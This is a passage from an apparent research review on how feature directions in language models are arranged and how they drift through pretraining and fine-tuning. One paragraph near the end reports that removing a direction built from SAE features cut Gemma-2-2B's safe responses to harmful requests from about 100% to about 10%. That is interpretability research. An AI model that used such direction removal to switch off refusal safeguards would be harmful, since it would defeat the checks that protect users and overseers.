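To test the idea on real text, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words such as prepositions. Each training example recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress this list of 10,000 zeros and ones and then reconstruct it. The paper calls this setup Bag-of-Words Superposition. Because the features were known in advance, the researchers could read their directions from $W$ without an SAE.

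With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters on a UMAP map, including groups for verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. UMAP can exaggerate clusters, but this evidence is better than a single map because the clusters weakened and returned as the theory predicts, and the categories didn't come from the map. A language model sorted 4,000 words into categories, and the researchers corrected its sorting by hand.

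Language models usually train with weight decay, but it is hard to say whether they have as little room per feature as the 200-dimensional network, which had 50 words per dimension. The 800-dimensional network had 12.5. A typical Gemma Scope SAE has about seven features per dimension, but researchers choose that ratio, and nobody knows how many features the model itself has.

The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. The same circle appeared in the principal components of the raw word lists, because January occurs more often with February or December than with August. Prieto and colleagues trained a new decoder without a ReLU to recover the months, and it accounted for 98% of the variance in whether each month was present ($R^2 = 0.98$). The months overlap, since no two have perpendicular directions, but recovering them doesn't require filtering out the overlap.

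"Christmas" lay in the same direction as the months it appears with, so including "December" in a text raised the reconstructed value of "Christmas". A text that listed all twelve months had almost no effect on that value, because directions spread evenly around a circle cancel out when added.

For rarer words, the network relied heavily on context. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an $R^2$ above 0.5 on real texts, but close to zero when the word was the only one in the input. In 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved the word's reconstruction. Context also helped in 81% of the samples for "Christmas" and in every sample for "mbar", a unit of air pressure. When similar contexts appeared without the word "Beatles", the bias and ReLU suppressed the false signal, so both mechanisms acted on the same word.

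How much the directions for a group of words overlap also depends on how common the words are. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the network, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered pattern. Common features seem to get their own directions first. Two equally related pairs could therefore have different cosine similarities just because one is more frequent, which could make a cluster hard to interpret.

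Words that the network hardly represented, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, still grouped by category. The network had placed them along directions they shared with related words without recording much about each one individually. A direction near the chemistry cluster is therefore weak evidence that a network precisely represents a particular chemical concept.

### Word vectors and shared contexts

The link between co-occurrence and geometry is much older than SAEs. Word2vec learns its vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. As *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) recounts, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that this amounts to factorising a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI):

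$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j\approx\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

Here $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. Words that appear together as often as chance predicts have a PMI of zero, so their vectors should be perpendicular. Words that appear together twenty times as often have a PMI of about 3. The usual version of word2vec shifts every value in the table by the same constant. The formula describes dot products, which also depend on the vectors' lengths, but like the bag-of-words experiments, it implies that words that appear together should have similar directions.

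Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use this relationship to explain the circle of months. How often two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the gap between them. The dot products between their vectors should then also depend only on the gap, so moving every month forward by one leaves the whole table of dot products unchanged. This is possible only if some rotation carries each month's vector to the next and returns to the start after twelve steps. For month $t$, the vectors have the form

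$$\mathbf{w}_t=\Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\ \dots\Big)$$

The first two coordinates trace the circle. Later coordinates add smaller ripples, because co-occurrence changes smoothly with the gap. The predicted shapes matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a large language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

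Karkada and colleagues also deleted all the statistics on how often months appear with one another and recomputed the word vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The months (excluding "May", which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the correct order. The information came from how often each month appears with other words. For example, "ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, which helps place the months relative to one another. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

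Two words can therefore have similar directions without ever appearing together, provided they appear with the same other words. The spellings "colour" and "color" are a simple case. Suppose that each has an invented association of 0.6 with "paint", that they have no association with each other, and that every word has an association of 1 with itself:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.6\\0&1&0.6\\0.6&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

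With one dimension, the best approximation gives "paint" the value 0.96 and both "colour" and "color" the value 0.68, so the two spellings have a cosine similarity of 1. A second dimension allows them to separate, and their cosine similarity falls to −0.04. In a real vocabulary, hundreds of words would link the two spellings, making their shared component much stronger and allowing it to persist in more dimensions.

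Words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so a network that learned only from contexts would put many of them close together. This weakens the case for treating similar meaning as a separate cause of the geometry. Nava and Wyart's explanation of hierarchies, described earlier, relies on the same kind of context statistics.

### Geometry that serves a computation

Co-occurrence can't explain every pattern, because some appear when the inputs are uncorrelated. In one experiment by Prieto and colleagues, a network learns to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, so that 100 plus 20 is 7. In another, a network learns the compass direction from one large US city to another, for example, that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of numbers or cities appears only once in the data, so no two are correlated, but the features for the numbers still form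 circles and those for the cities form a map.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores latitude along one direction and longitude along another, plotting cities on those two axes produces a map. The map results from how the network solves the task, so it would appear even if the network had enough dimensions to give every city its own direction.

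They ran two tests of whether the networks use these directions. In one, they kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the remaining dimensions, over 90% of the total, with their average values. In the other, they removed only the value-coding directions.

| What the network kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on wrap-around addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
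| Only value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Both networks therefore rely almost entirely on a few directions. In the city network, a linear readout trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the map also holds for cities that weren't used to find it.

A language model could form a circle of months because months have cyclic correlations in text, or because a circle is useful for working out which month comes six months after August. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated how Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions. The model has a circle of months at the position of the word "August", but it finds the answer by addition rather than by moving around that circle. At layer 18 it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same machinery that it uses for ordinary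 sums, and later layers convert 14 to February.

The evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the opposite direction, an activation from a question about August made the model complete a sum with 14. The model represented the sum with circles whose periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal arithmetic rather than a calendar. A circle of months for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

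This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' finding that moving "Monday" around the weekday circle changes the model's answer. Later layers can get the day in the question from the circle even if the addition happens elsewhere. The month circle probably comes from text statistics, and the decimal circles from the demands of arithmetic. Explaining an ordered shape in a model therefore requires checking both the correlations in the text and how the model uses the shape.

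### Separate encoders and deeper networks

The bag-of-words network uses one matrix for both compression and reconstruction, but SAEs and language models generally don't have this restriction. If the encoder $W$ and decoder $V$ are separate, the reconstruction depends only on the product $V^{T}W$. In a linear network, the reconstruction error alone then doesn't determine the angles between features, for the same reason that a language model's predictions don't determine the angles between its token vectors. Adding weight decay on both matrices makes the angles determined again, because the pair with the smallest squared weights for a given projection has $V=W$.

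A separate decoder can also remove some of the interference that remains with a tied one. For uncorrelated features whose directions are spread as evenly as possible, Shi and colleagues show that the best separate linear decoder reduces the squared error by a factor equal to the number of features per dimension. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, that is a factor of 50. Overlap therefore adds much less error when the detectors can be learned freely, which weakens the pressure thought to drive features apart.

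Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied how these choices affect SAEs. They argue that cosine similarity is an incomplete measure of interference, because two features that are never active together can't interfere however close they are. For features with unit directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$, they define effective interference as

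$$I_{ij}=(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\times\Pr(\text{both active})\times\mathrm{E}[f_i f_j\mid\text{both active}]$$

This is the average amount that the overlap contributes to the squared length of the reconstruction, counted once for each order of the pair. In the earlier "enzyme" example, biology had strength 2, chemistry had strength 1, and their cosine similarity was 0.64. The squared length was $4+1+2\times1.28=7.56$, and the overlap contributed about a third of it.

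Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, varying how closely the encoder had to match the decoder. When the encoder and decoder shared the same unit-length vectors and there was no bias, features that were often and strongly active together ended up close to perpendicular. More of these pairs pointed in similar directions when the researchers added a bias, let the encoder's vectors change length, or separated the encoder from the decoder entirely. With separate encoders, the overlaps accounted for roughly 40–50% of the squared length before positive and negative contributions cancelled, and 15–25% after. Publicly released SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, all with separate encoders, showed similar patterns.

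The result for the most restricted SAEs seems to contradict Prieto and colleagues, who found that correlated features align in a network with tied weights. The difference lies in the lengths of the vectors. Costa and Tolooshams show that for two active features of equal strength in a tied network without a bias, a small training step reduces a positive cosine similarity $\rho$ only if

$$\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2+\|\mathbf{w}_j\|^2>\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

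Unit-length vectors always meet this condition because each feature already supplies its full signal, so any contribution from the other overshoots the target. Two vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$, as in the shared arrangement of the two-feature example, never meet it, so nothing pushes them apart. The proof covers only one small training step with two active features, but it explains why the same correlation can lead to different angles.

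These results concern the directions an SAE learns, which may differ from the ones the model uses. Here, "constructive" interference means only that the overlap makes the reconstruction vector longer, not necessarily more accurate. This is a weaker sense of the term than Prieto and colleagues use.

There is less evidence from deeper networks. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and again found semantic clusters and a circle of months. However, the transformer was trained to list the words that had appeared so far rather than predict the next one, so it was still solving a version of the bag-of-words problem. The match that Karkada and colleagues found in a large language model is more relevant, but their proof covers only word vectors, which are the same in every context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle in a language model's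 later layers was rounder, which word co-occurrence alone doesn't explain.

### What the explanation predicts for biology and chemistry

If co-occurrence causes clustering, biology features should be closer to chemistry features than to law features. The bag-of-words network offers some direct support. On its map for 200 dimensions, words for biology, chemistry, medicine and astronomy formed smaller groups inside a larger science cluster. However, these are individual words in a small network, not SAE features in a language model.

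Comparing pairs with the same phi, as proposed earlier, wouldn't be enough to check whether co-occurrence is the whole cause. The month experiment shows that features can be close because they co-occur with the same other features, even if they never co-occur with each other. A biology feature and a chemistry feature might rarely be active together and still both co-occur with features for molecules, laboratories and journal citations. A better test would compute each feature's phi with every other feature, then match pairs on both their direct phi and the similarity of their two lists. If chemistry features were still closer to biology features than law features were, there would have to be another cause.

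For the same reason, deleting every document that covers both subjects and retraining the model might change very little. A researcher would also have to break the indirect links, for example by training on text in which biology and chemistry share much less vocabulary.

Co-occurrence doesn't distinguish subject from format. Features for citations, units, Latin names and whatever else is common in scientific writing appear alongside features for topics like biology and chemistry, so they should all end up in the same region. This fits the coarse groups that Li and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, which could reflect format as much as subject.

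## How individual feature directions move during training

Almost all the feature directions discussed so far come from finished models. To see how their arrangement develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved throughout its training. Most use Pythia, a family of language models for which the research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints per model. These come from step 0, when the weights are random, from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then from every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

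A researcher who trains a separate SAE on each checkpoint has to match features between the SAEs before measuring drift, the change in a feature's direction between two checkpoints. SAEs start from random weights and number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 might respond to Arabic script at step 10,000 and to semicolons at step 20,000.

### Three ways to follow a feature

One option is to train the SAEs separately and pair up similar features afterwards. Pairing by direction would defeat the purpose, because a feature that had turned by 80 degrees would lose its partner, and the remaining pairs would all show little drift. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, therefore paired features by activity. They ran the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and computed the correlation

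$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s\big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)\big(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_s\big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s\big(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\big)^2}}$$

where $a_u(s)$ is the strength of feature $u$ on token $s$ at the first checkpoint, $a_v(s)$ is the strength of feature $v$ at the second, and the bars are averages. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and dropped pairs below 0.5.

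The one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation can separate a feature from its closest match. Suppose feature A has a correlation of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 1.0, so the algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6. Training the SAEs separately also causes errors, because two SAEs learn partly different features even from identical activations. A feature without a partner may therefore still be present in the model.

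*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SAE-Track, in which only the first SAE starts from random weights. Each later SAE starts from the previous one's finished weights and trains briefly on the next checkpoint's activations. Each feature therefore keeps its number while its direction changes, so there is no need to pair features between SAEs. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million.

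This relies on activations changing little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, a single training step moves an activation vector by at most $\eta LG$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (which scales each update to the weights), $G$ is a limit on the size of the gradient and $L$ is a limit on how fast activations change with the weights. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the limit on total movement grows with every step, so a feature can come to represent something different between checkpoints while keeping the same number.

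The third option is a crosscoder, an SAE variant that reads many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. If $\mathbf{a}^t(x)$ is the activation vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, the crosscoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_e^t\,\mathbf{a}^t(x)+\mathbf{b}_e\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^t(x)=W_d^t\,\mathbf{f}(x)+\mathbf{b}_d^t$$

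where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has a single strength on each token, shared by all checkpoints, but a separate decoder vector for every checkpoint. Those 32 vectors trace the feature's path through training.

The decoder vectors can also change length. The sparsity penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector and sums the result over checkpoints. If a feature isn't present at some checkpoint, a long vector would increase both the penalty and the reconstruction error, so training shrinks it. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the length as a measure of how far the feature has developed. To check this, they trained linear classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the vector's length, so features with shorter vectors tended to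 be harder to detect.

Crosscoders need a lot of memory and compute. The largest one for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features and read 768-dimensional activations, so its encoders and decoders contained about 4.8 billion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself.

### Meaning settles before direction

Xu and colleagues mainly studied layer 4 of the 24-layer model Pythia-410M. They distinguished token-level features, which respond mostly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to several related tokens. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, was active on both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()".

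Token-level features were present from step 0. This is possible in an untrained network because a token's initial vector, though random, is the same wherever the token appears. Concept-level features formed later, and the intermediate examples Xu and colleagues show come from roughly steps 5,000 to 11,000. Some features also changed meaning. One responded to both senses of "firm" at step 0, but mainly to the company sense by the end of training.

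To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the final checkpoint. They then ran the same texts through earlier checkpoints and computed

$$M_i(t)=\underset{\mathbf{x}\neq\mathbf{y}\,\in\,A_i^t}{\mathrm{mean}}\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\;-\;\underset{\mathbf{x}\neq\mathbf{y}\,\in\,R^t}{\mathrm{mean}}\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$$

Here $A_i^t$ is the set of activation vectors for those 25 tokens at checkpoint $t$, and $R^t$ is a set for randomly chosen tokens. If the 25 vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and the random ones 0.3, the measure is 0.4. Subtracting the random average corrects for shared directions, much as centring does. This version of the measure uses only the final SAE, so mistakes in tracking features between checkpoints can't affect it.

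For token-level features, the measure was usually high from the start. For concept-level features, it generally started low, rose smoothly and levelled off, a pattern Xu and colleagues describe as three phases. The measure stops working if all activation vectors become nearly parallel. This happened early in the training of one GPT-2 model, where the random average approached 1 and pushed the measure towards zero for every feature.

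Each feature's direction was tracked by computing the cosine similarity between its decoder vector at each checkpoint and its final decoder vector. For most features, this similarity started low, rose quickly in the middle phase and then levelled off. Many features kept changing direction after their meaning had settled, as judged by the passages that activated them most. The results were similar in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two GPT-2 models, and in deeper layers of Pythia-410M.

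Some of this delay may arise because labels are coarser than angles. A feature could turn by 20 degrees without changing how a reader would label its top passages. Decoder vectors can also move because the SAE is still training, even if the model doesn't change. Repeatedly retraining an SAE on the same checkpoint would show how large this effect is. Xu and colleagues ran a different control, starting from the final SAE and working backwards through the checkpoints. The curves had the same overall shape, so they probably don't arise only because early features take up the SAE's capacity.

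Stecher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the correlation of activity instead of labels. In each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, they followed about 50 features that stayed matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. At step 1,000, the activity of these features already correlated strongly with their final activity, but their directions were close to random relative to their final directions. The strong correlation in activity is partly due to the selection, which favours features with stable activity. The selection doesn't take direction into account, so it can't explain why the directions were still so different from their final ones.

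They also tested whether the early directions still work in the finished Pythia-160M. Replacing these features' decoder directions with those from step 1,000 raised the model's prediction loss by 0.96 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Removing the features entirely raised it by 0.90, so using the old directions was no better than removing the features. However, almost all the increase from removal came from features for broken characters and other fragments. Removing the 32 features with reasonably clear labels raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, so we can learn little from this test about features with recognisable meanings.

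The directions in this study are also less certain because Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on about 256,000 activation vectors, which is very few for 49,152 features. But poor training should add noise at every checkpoint, so it doesn't easily explain why the directions became steadily more like the final ones.

### A turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues found a much sharper change. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and sorted most features into two groups by the lengths of their decoder vectors. Initialisation features exist in the randomly initialised network, weaken and recover around step 128, and then gradually fade. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak in length at various later times. Most emergent features last for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints.

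Ge and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of emergent features in Pythia-160M between every pair of checkpoints. Each feature's directions before and after about step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. The features rotated more slowly after that, and their final directions were still noticeably similar to their directions just after step 1,000.

However, this result may show that most features appear around step 1,000, not that existing features change direction. The crosscoder gives every feature a decoder vector at every checkpoint, even when the model doesn't use that feature. Emergent features barely exist before step 1,000, so their early vectors are short and may point in meaningless directions. Ge and colleagues also report projections, and the projection of a short vector is small whatever its angle, unless one first scales the vectors to length one. Making the same comparison for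 initialisation features, which exist before and after step 1,000, would help to separate the two explanations.

The right angles can't be an artefact of the crosscoder's starting point, because a feature's 32 decoder vectors are identical when crosscoder training begins. That shared starting point could, however, explain some of the similarity between later checkpoints.

The timing was consistent across several checks. Emergent features also began to form around step 1,000 in two Pythia-160M models trained from other random starting points, in a GPT-2 model, and when Ge and colleagues trained the crosscoder on different text or on only 16 checkpoints. These checks measured the lengths of the vectors, not their directions. The timing is also approximate, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

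In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the readout at 32 checkpoints. The readout is the matrix that converts the final activation vector into predictions, and it has one row per token. This requires only the model's weights, not text or activations. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, a linear classifier could use the readout's rows to distinguish all 35 word categories they tested, such as nouns for animals. The readout therefore begins to be organised by meaning at roughly the time when Ge and colleagues see features emerge in the middle layers.

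One possible cause is the learning rate, which rises during a warmup period that ends at step 1,430. He and colleagues tested this by training small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warmup didn't change when the typical readout feature reached its greatest length. But that peak came at step 64 in the standard run, long before either warmup ended, so the test can't rule out an effect of warmup near step 1,000. Quadrupling the readout's learning rate moved the peak to step 32, so training settings can affect the timing.

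Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple statistics and only then builds most of its features. Early in training, Pythia's predictions quickly came to match how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. More complex features tended to reach peak strength later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time of peak strength, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation in timing.

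The order is clearer for specific kinds of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which detect a repeating sequence and help the model continue it, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

### Features that emerge, persist or vanish

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when features become useful for a task, using subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after a plural subject. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on Pythia-1B checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so these are roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 136,000. The first checkpoint comes before the turn that Ge and colleagues describe, and the second comes after it.

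For each checkpoint $c$, Bayazit and colleagues estimated a feature's effect on the answer. They used the score $m=\log p(\text{wrong verb})-\log p(\text{correct verb})$ and estimated how much it would change if they set the feature to zero. If this change is $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$ for feature $i$, the feature's relative effect is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

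The three values for each feature add up to 1, apart from rounding:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

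Detectors for particular words and fragments tended to lose importance, while detectors for grammatical categories gained it. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens shared more of the important features than those at 1 billion and 286 billion. New features continued to appear after the model's accuracy had levelled off. But many features had some effect at all three checkpoints, so training didn't replace all of them around step 1,000.

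BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, showed a related change. After training on 6 billion tokens, it had separate features for some grammatical functions in different languages, such as one for main verbs in English only. By 341 billion tokens, the most important features for grammatical agreement overlapped more between languages, particularly languages written in Latin script.

A feature that seems to emerge or vanish in a crosscoder may have been in the model all along. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows how the sparsity penalty can cause this when researchers compare a base model with its chat version, and the same reasoning applies to checkpoints. Suppose a feature should contribute a vector of length $c$ to the reconstruction at some checkpoint, and the crosscoder gives it length $\hat c$. With the usual penalty, training minimises

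$$(c-\hat c)^2+\lambda\hat c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat c=\max\!\big(0,\ c-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, a feature that should contribute 0.4 at an early checkpoint and 3 at a late one gets 0 and 2.5 instead. It would seem to emerge between the two checkpoints, although it had only grown stronger. The relative effects in the table have the same weakness, because a feature with a zero decoder vector at a checkpoint can't affect the answer there. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large contributions but is almost proportional to small ones, so it can also hide weak features.

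Crosscoders can also split one long-lived concept into several short-lived features. Ge and colleagues found three features for long stretches of repeated text, each present in a different period of training. As they enlarged the crosscoder from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the concept split into more and more features, but almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. Such cases were rare and mostly involved features that are active very often. The preposition feature in the table might be another example. Pythia-1B already passed more than 90% of the agreement tests by 4 billion tokens, so it would be surprising if it had no earlier way of representing prepositions.

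Whether a crosscoder finds features that fade after initialisation can also depend heavily on a few very early checkpoints. In He and colleagues' main crosscoder for the Pythia-1B readout, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

### Gradual phases and a single turning point

Xu and colleagues describe three gradual phases, while Ge and colleagues describe one universal turning point. Much of the difference comes from what they plotted. Suppose a feature points along $\mathbf{u}$ until step 1,000, switches to a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$, and then rotates steadily by another 60 degrees, staying perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$ throughout. Its cosine similarity with its final direction would be 0 before the switch, jump to 0.5, and then climb to 1. On a logarithmic time axis, this would look like the three phases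 that Xu and colleagues report: a flat start, a rapid rise and a plateau. Comparing every pair of checkpoints would instead show the switch at step 1,000 as the turning point.

The claim that features form gradually is based mainly on the progress measure, which tracks how similar activation vectors become and doesn't involve decoder directions. Ge and colleagues also found that some features emerge gradually and others abruptly. The two studies therefore agree more than you would expect from their descriptions.

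SAE-Track could still blur a sudden change. Each later SAE starts from the directions of the one before it and trains on at most a twentieth as many tokens as the first, which may be too few for a feature to rotate 90 degrees. The rise would then appear too late in the forward series and too early in the backward one. Xu and colleagues report the same overall pattern in both, so this delay can't be the whole explanation, but they don't compare the timing precisely. The difference in layers could also matter. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M already exist at initialisation, so an early layer should show less sudden change than a middle one.

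The findings conflict more sharply on feature directions at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues found them close to random relative to the final ones, while Ge and colleagues found that directions just after the turn were still noticeably similar to the final ones. Both could be right if the directions were still changing at step 1,000, because Stecher and colleagues' next checkpoint was at step 10,000. Training many crosscoders or SAEs on densely spaced checkpoints from steps 500 to 3,000 would settle this, but someone would first have to train a model and save those checkpoints. All three methods would also count a rotation of the whole activation space as drift, even though it would leave the angles between features unchanged.

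### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests seems to move its feature directions much less than pretraining does. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations increased the SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

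We can estimate how much rotation that allows. If a feature turns by an angle $\theta$, its old direction misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of its variance, so a rotation of 10 degrees would leave 3% unexplained. If all features rotated equally and no others captured the missed variance, the average rotation would be about 10 degrees at most. Other features can capture some of it, so the true rotation could be larger, but rotations near 90 degrees throughout would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

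Galichin and colleagues use "feature drift" to mean a change in when features are active, not a change in their directions. They looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the Jaccard similarity between the two models' sets of active features was 0.1 to 0.5. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features in new contexts. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline, because a random change of the same size to an activation vector would also alter which features are active.

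Galichin and colleagues' best evidence concerns refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether the chat model refuses a request. To approximate that direction, they picked the 64 features whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful prompts and combined their decoder vectors. Removing the combined direction from the model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to about 10%. When they used the base model's activity to pick the features instead, only 5 of the 64 matched the first set, and removing the new combined direction cut the share only to about 70%.

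Directions learned from the base model are therefore enough to control a behaviour that the model acquired in fine-tuning. However, their combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for. Some of the remainder could be a new direction, or an old one that rotated.

Stecher and colleagues make the opposite prediction, that fine-tuning will rotate directions and leave features' activity patterns mostly intact. Neither study tests this directly, because Galichin and colleagues hold the directions fixed and Stecher and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model. The usual crosscoder comparison wouldn't settle it either. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes, researchers classify features by the relative lengths of their two decoder vectors:

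$$R_i=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{fine-tuned}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 counts as shared, but a feature that rotated by 90 degrees without changing length would also have a value of 0.5. A better test would be to train two copies of the base model's SAE further on the same text, one using the base model's activations and the other using the fine-tuned model's. If features rotated much further in the second copy, the cause would be the change in the model, not the extra SAE training.

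## Whether relations between features change during training

Feature directions drift a long way during pretraining, but a cluster stays intact if all its features turn in the same way. We therefore can't infer from drift alone whether clusters form or dissolve. That depends on the features' relative geometry, which is the set of cosine similarities between all pairs of features.

### Features that turn together

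Rotating a vector means multiplying it by a matrix $R$ for which $R^TR=I$. If the same rotation acts on every feature direction, then

$$(R\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot(R\mathbf{d}_j)=\mathbf{d}_i^{T}R^{T}R\,\mathbf{d}_j=\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

Setting $i=j$ shows that lengths don't change either, so every cosine similarity stays the same.

Suppose three features lie in a plane at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and training turns all of them by 90 degrees:

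| Feature | Earlier direction | Later direction | Cosine with earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Chemistry | (0.94, 0.34) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0 |
| Medicine | (0.77, 0.64) | (−0.64, 0.77) | 0 |

The directions for biology and chemistry still have a cosine similarity of 0.94, and those for biology and medicine have a similarity of 0.77, even though nothing remains of the earlier directions by the usual measure of drift.

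Small drift can also dissolve a cluster. Suppose 50 features each have a component of 0.3 along a shared direction and are otherwise perpendicular to one another, so that every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.09. If each feature loses its shared component, it turns by only 17 degrees and has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its earlier direction, but the features are now perpendicular and no longer form a cluster. The large changes in direction around step 1,000 are therefore compatible with clusters forming, dissolving or staying as they were.

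### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment estimates how much of the change between two checkpoints is a shared rotation. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the activation vectors for the same tokens at two checkpoints, with one token per row and the mean subtracted. The best single rotation is

$$R=\arg\min_{R^TR=I}\|A_2R-A_1\|_F^2$$

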